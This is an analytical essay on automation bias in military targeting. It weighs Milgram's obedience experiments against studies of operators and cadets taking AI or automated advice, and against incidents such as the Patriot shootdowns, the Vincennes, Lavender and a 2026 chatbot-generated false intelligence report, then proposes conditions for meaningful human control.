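Students who thought the aid made them more accurate committed more errors of commission (a correlation of 0.59), as Grant's case would suggest. The correlation was slightly higher (0.66) for students who said the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the tasks. That sounds like Milgram's agentic state, but these students may have meant only that they left the gauges to the machine, not that they felt excused from blame. Because the students answered these questions after the session, the correlations cannot show whether their views of the aid came before their errors.

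A second experiment in the report, with 144 students working alone or in pairs, is more informative about remedies. One group was told that they could check the aid's instructions and another that they must. A third was told to check and also told about the errors people tend to make with automation. The third group made an average of 2.59 errors of commission, significantly fewer than the first group's 3.84 and the second's 3.31. Neither adding the word "Verify" to each instruction nor adding a second crew member had an effect. If the students had been following the aid out of obedience, the experimenter's order to check it should have done a lot to counteract that, but learning about common errors helped more than the order alone.

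Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in a 2000 paper that students made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable made no significant difference, although pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. Those pilots may just have been more careful to begin with. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless the researchers had made them accountable.

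Accountability might help Grant by giving him a reason to look harder at the lorries, but it could make matters worse for Ellis if she has to answer to a commander who counts approvals.

### West Point cadets and civilians

More recent evidence suggests that people can resist bad advice fairly well. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age who had been to university. The civilians came from an earlier experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries.

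Respondents judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing or was still in training.

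Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which respondents had enough information to check the answer themselves. When the AI's advice was wrong, the predicted rate of switching to it was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in training, but whether it was an AI or a human made no significant difference to them. The cadets seem to have believed the adviser rather than obeyed it, since they responded to evidence of its competence.

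The study also reports a good deal of algorithm aversion, but its figures are weak evidence that either group was averse to algorithms. Of all the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent and followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent. For civilians, the shares were 45.1 percent and 9.0 percent. Only about half of those rounds had correct advice, so the figures imply that people "rejected" it roughly nine times in ten. That is hard to believe unless the count includes people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

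It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may have helped, and the cadets did know more about AI. Horowitz and Kahn had found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to automation bias. Those with the least knowledge were slightly averse to AI, and those with the most were better balanced. Yet when Kahn and colleagues controlled for respondents' background in AI, only being at West Point predicted who followed wrong advice, while background in AI and accuracy in practice did not.

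The samples differed in other ways too. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. The cadets were volunteers from a single course who earned a small amount of credit, and 72 percent were men, compared with 43 percent of the civilians. The design could not measure errors of omission, and no one ordered the respondents to follow the advice. Kahn and colleagues note that a military might instruct its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and an experiment on individual judgement would not detect the effect of such an instruction.

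### Why the results differ so much

Part of the gap between 8.3 percent and Holbrook's 58.3 percent comes from how the researchers counted. Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases in which the robot disagreed with the participant. Kahn and colleagues counted every round with wrong advice, including those in which the respondent had already made the same mistake and so had no reason to switch. During practice, cadets were right 77 percent of the time and civilians 52 percent. If their first answers in the easier rounds were about as accurate, cadets gave in to roughly 11 percent of the wrong advice that contradicted them, and civilians to roughly 35 percent. These rough estimates put the civilians much closer to Holbrook's participants, but the cadets are still far below them.

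The evidence available to participants probably explains much of the remaining difference between the tasks. In Holbrook's task, each symbol vanished after 650 milliseconds and the image that came back contained nothing that could settle the question, so participants had only their memory to weigh against the robot's advice. In the aircraft task, respondents had several seconds to compare visible features with a guide. The sample advice screen that Kahn and colleagues published does not show the aircraft again, so the evidence may not have stayed in view while people reconsidered. But they had been able to work out an answer from it and could remember their reasons. A direct test would compare the same people's responses to wrong advice when the features are visible and when they are hidden.

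The students in the flight simulator followed about two-thirds of the aid's wrong instructions, even though accurate gauges were on the screen throughout. They were steering at the same time, and the aid gave its instructions before they had formed a view of their own. The cadets had one task and committed to an answer before any advice arrived. Committing first does not seem to be enough to prevent deference, however, because Holbrook's participants did the same and then deferred to their robot, even though it had told them it could be wrong.

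An operator who watches live video of a building and has time to study it has something like the cadets' advantages. An operator who sees only a map marker based on intercepts they cannot open is closer to the position of Holbrook's participants. Better training in how to check a target would not help this second operator much, because there is nothing on the screen to check.

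## Trained soldiers, chains of command and meaningful human control

Milgram's participants were civilians who had just met the experimenter and could leave with their $4.50. Operators belong to an armed force, have trained for the job, and answer to commanders who can affect their careers. Milgram expected war to make people more obedient than his laboratory did. Some of these differences probably do increase obedience, but others should reduce it, and several have more to do with whether operators believe the software.

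### What changes between the laboratory and combat

Military training teaches people to follow orders quickly, but it also teaches them whom they may not attack. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency and outcome processing* (2020), Emilie Caspar, Salvatore Lo Bue and colleagues let people earn money by giving someone painful shocks, sometimes by free choice and sometimes on orders. Their results suggested that working in a strict hierarchy weakens the sense of agency, the feeling of having caused an outcome, even when people choose freely. But trained officers had a stronger sense of agency. The researchers compared existing groups, so the officers may have differed before their training.

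Soldiers must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. Under the US Manual for Courts-Martial, they should presume that an order is lawful, and they disobey at their own risk unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. The duty to refuse unlawful orders should make people more willing to refuse an order to shoot prisoners. It helps much less when targeting software may have misidentified a warehouse, because a strike on a supposed weapons store looks lawful.

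The person targeted also differs from Milgram's learner, who had only forgotten word pairs. An operator may think that an enemy fighter will kill people if left alone, which makes approval easier but also means that many approvals involve no conflict with conscience. A high approval rate in war is therefore poor evidence of obedience unless operators privately doubted the targets.

Repetition could make operators more or less likely to defer. Milgram's participants kept shocking the same man at slightly higher voltages, so anyone who stopped had to explain to himself why the previous shock had been acceptable. An operator judges a new target each time and can reject one without condemning the earlier strikes. But a long run of correct recommendations gives the operator good reason to trust the next one and check it less.

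Time pressure mostly makes it harder to catch the machine's mistakes. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey in which people screened luggage X-rays in either 4.5 or 9 seconds. Time pressure hurt their performance with or without a decision aid, and they agreed with many of the aid's incorrect recommendations. In another experiment by Tatasciore and Loft, people assigning unmanned vehicles to missions noticed fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds instead of 25.

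Delay also has more serious consequences in war. Nobody was in danger if a participant in Milgram's laboratory stopped, but an operator who hesitates may let an attack on friendly troops go ahead, and may have to explain the delay to a superior. The operator may obey out of fear of the superior, but also has a moral reason to approve the strike, because it may protect the troops. That reason can lead a conscientious operator to strike on weak evidence.

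### The command behind the machine

The analogy is weakest when it treats the software as the experimenter, because software that recommends targets has no rank and usually gives no orders. The analogy works better if the authority is the command that fielded the system. Commanders decide which software to use, what confidence threshold it must meet to propose a target, how many targets they want each day and how long the staff may spend on each. These demands reach the operator through the software's recommendations.

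This version also answers the objection that no commander stands behind the operator. Obedience fell sharply when Milgram's experimenter left the room and gave instructions by telephone. Some participants secretly gave weaker shocks than instructed while assuring him that they were following the procedure. An operator could not hide disobedience in this way if the system logged every rejection and the time it took. A commander could read the log without being in the room and see who was slowing progress through the list.

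The revised analogy is also imperfect, because Milgram's experimenter demanded each shock, whereas a commander who asks for 100 targets a day has not ordered any particular strike. An operator can reject the warehouse and look for another target without disobeying. The analogy is close only when the quota is so high, or the time so short, that nobody could meet the quota while rejecting doubtful targets.

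In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz argue that dispassionate, systematic killing has its own moral dangers. It encourages people to devalue those they target, and it erodes the moral agency of those who kill. They are responding to defenders of autonomous weapons, who say that these weapons will kill more precisely and without the emotions that lead soldiers to break the rules. Renic and Schwarz draw on the history of systematic killing, so their argument does not depend on Milgram's results. The most similar work in psychology is Herbert Kelman's 1973 account of massacres. Kelman named authorization, routine and dehumanization as the processes that weaken moral restraint, and of these only authorization resembles what Milgram studied.

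Their argument can explain why an organization might come to approve strikes with little thought even if no operator feels pressured by orders. But this kind of history cannot show how much a particular piece of software contributes, because the worst cases of systematic killing also involved ideologies that called for it.

### Cadets with an AI adviser

A Belgian-led team tested military personnel on decisions involving a moral conflict, which the West Point experiment on identifying aircraft did not. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Adriana Salatino, Arthur Prével, Emilie Caspar and Salvatore Lo Bue had cadets play drone operators who decided whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. Each cadet completed one block without an AI, one with an "aggressive" AI and one with a "conservative" AI.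 Some scenarios posed a moral conflict and others had a clear answer.

The AI's input influenced the cadets' decisions in the morally difficult scenarios. They also said they felt less responsible when working with either AI. This matters for the revised analogy because a commander could change what operators do by choosing an aggressive system, without giving them an order.

The researchers also measured agency indirectly, using a method they had explained in an earlier paper on the task, *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (2023). Participants estimate the time between their action and its outcome, which tends to feel shorter when they acted intentionally. Unlike a direct question about responsibility, this measure gives them little chance to present themselves well. In the 2025 study, it indicated a stronger sense of agency in the morally difficult scenarios. The cadets were apparently not in a passive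 state like the one Milgram described, even though they reported less responsibility when an AI advised them.

The team's experiment on time pressure gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Its 36 participants, all cadets or officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide, with or without an AI's recommendation. After each decision they rated their responsibility from −100 ("not at all") to 100 ("fully").

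| Condition | Average responsibility rating |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 75.2 |
| With AI | 69.1 |
| 15 seconds to decide | 73.3 |
| 4 seconds to decide | 70.8 |

Both differences were statistically significant but small on a 200-point scale, and participants still felt largely responsible in every condition. They attacked in 96 percent of the scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 60 percent of the morally difficult ones, and 2 percent of those where it was clearly wrong. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of the AI or the time limit on how often participants attacked. They suggest that time pressure may lead to over-reliance on the AI, but they do not report how often participants followed its advice, so the experiment cannot confirm this.

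Neither experiment shows that people felt less responsible because they saw the AI as an authority. Sharing a decision with any adviser, including a human colleague, might diffuse responsibility and lower the ratings just as much. Comparing a human adviser with an AI one would help to test this.

AI advice does not always change decisions. In 2024, researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra had participants decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenarios. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* reports that AI that helped participants interpret what they saw had no significant influence in fairly simple situations where they trusted their own senses. Real operators also get to know a system over months. To reflect this, the field study in *Robots in the moral loop* had 62 US military cadets work with a robotic adviser for three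 months and face moral problems that allowed intermediate choices.

### Four incidents

#### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it heading straight for the battery. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

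This is good evidence of deference to a machine, but the crew had every reason to think they were about to be hit. A US Defense Science Board task force also found in 2005 that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The F/A-18 case involved even less human judgement. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how a crew readied its launchers while the system was in automatic mode, and the system fired without anyone deciding to shoot.

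#### The USS Vincennes, 1988

The US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members told the captain that the plane was descending towards the ship, and one reported a military code, which he had probably picked up from another aircraft at the airport.

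The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the crew had fitted the data to the attack they expected. The captain deferred to his crew's reports, and better use of the machine's data could have saved the passengers. The interface may have contributed, since operators had to compare successive altitude readings to see whether an aircraft was climbing. The captain fired even though one officer had warned him that the aircraft might be a commercial flight.

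#### Lavender, 2023–24

Yuval Abraham (2024) reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said the army had checked a sample of the system's output, found it about 90 percent accurate, and then let staff adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. They said the main remaining check was whether the target was a man.

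One officer recalled superiors shouting at the staff for more targets, which fits the revised analogy well. Another, who said that everyone there had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, gave a different explanation: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." It sounds as if the machine served as a moral buffer for him, but also as if he wanted the strikes to happen.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. Both sides could be partly right, because staff may not have had time to follow a written rule requiring independent checks. If the officers are right, they deferred mainly to commanders who had told them they could skip the checks.

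#### The false report about a Chinese ship, 2026

Lillis and Cohen (2026) wrote for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that a report had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials examined the report more closely only just before the planned operation and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

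Schuler (2026) recounts in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that an analyst at a special operations command asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The analyst then used AI again to format the answer as a standard intelligence report. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that commanders treated the report as accurate, and that CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before.

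This account comes from four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. If the sources are right, the analyst believed the chatbot, much as Grant believed the targeting software in the warehouse example. The commanders then believed what looked like ordinary work by their own intelligence staff. They apparently did not know that AI had produced it, so a warning about automation bias would not have alerted them. Human review stopped the operation, but only when somebody went back to the underlying intelligence.

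### What human control would have to include

If operators tend to defer, a control standard has to specify the conditions under which they approve targets. How much time they need depends on what they have to check. A fixed minimum of a minute would be more than enough time to match a vehicle to a clear photograph, but it would not help an operator check an intercept they cannot open. When a missile may arrive within the minute, as the Patriot crew believed, people have to exercise most of their control earlier by deciding where the system may operate and when it may fire automatically.

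Operators also need evidence from outside the system they are checking. A second report is not independent if it is based on the same chatbot's answer. A force could label AI-generated claims and keep links to the raw intelligence, so that readers can see which parts a person has verified. Schuler reports, citing CNN, that US military and intelligence organizations use different systems and safety procedures and have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

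Accountability is harder to design. In the experiments on automated aids, making people answer for their accuracy reduced errors among students but had no significant effect among professional pilots. Holding only the operator accountable would spare the commanders who set the quota and the time limit. Those commanders should have to answer for those choices and for how often their staff approve bad targets.

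Operators need to be free to reject a target they doubt, as well as one they are sure is wrong. An operator who thinks a target is probably wrong may be unable to prove it, and few people will reject it if they have to justify rejections but not approvals. A commander could require reasons for approvals instead, and accept "not enough evidence" as grounds for rejection. The force could test whether this works by inserting known errors into training exercises and counting how many operators reject them. It would also need to count rejections of correct targets, because operators who reject everything are not exercising good judgement, and their caution may lead to deaths.

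Since 2017, a group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its negotiating text calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and drafts have included measures to reduce automation bias among operators. The group works by consensus and was due to report to the convention's review conference in 2026. The text would bind a state only if it were adopted as a treaty and the state joined.

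US policy avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording allows for the Patriot problem, since a commander may exercise judgement before an attack begins. It is also loose enough that 20 seconds could be considered appropriate. Under a separate US-led political declaration from 2023, states should train personnel to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Such training might help an operator like Grant, but not one like Ellis, who already doubts the software.

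### Whether human judgement deserves the protection

The international lawyers Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky defend the value of human choice in decisions to kill. One reason is that the law of war permits many attacks it does not require. A soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy who is asleep or running away, but may also decide not to. Replacing the soldier with a machine removes that possibility, even if the machine never breaks a rule.

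In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller objects that critics of these weapons compare machines with an idealized soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his emotions. Psychological research shows that biases, negative emotions and physical limits distort people's decisions, especially in combat. The *Vincennes* strongly supports his case, because the crew's fear and expectations overrode accurate data. But Heller's objection is strongest against the claim that people make fewer mistakes than machines. Someone could accept his objection and still want a person to be able to show mercy.

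Milgram's experiments can support either position. In his first published study, 26 of the 40 men went to 450 volts, which suggests that adding a human to a chain of command may add very little restraint and so supports Heller's position. The other 14 refused, which suggests that human choice has some value even under pressure, and across the pooled versions more than half of the participants refused at some point. Software that has wrongly classified a food store as a weapons store will recommend it as a target every time it gets the same data, whereas a team of operators may include somebody who refuses.

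An operator's ability to refuse gives little protection if commanders can pass a rejected target to other operators until someone approves it. Each of Milgram's participants could end their session by refusing. A military that wants the same protection would have to halt a strike when one operator refuses, until someone has re-examined the evidence.
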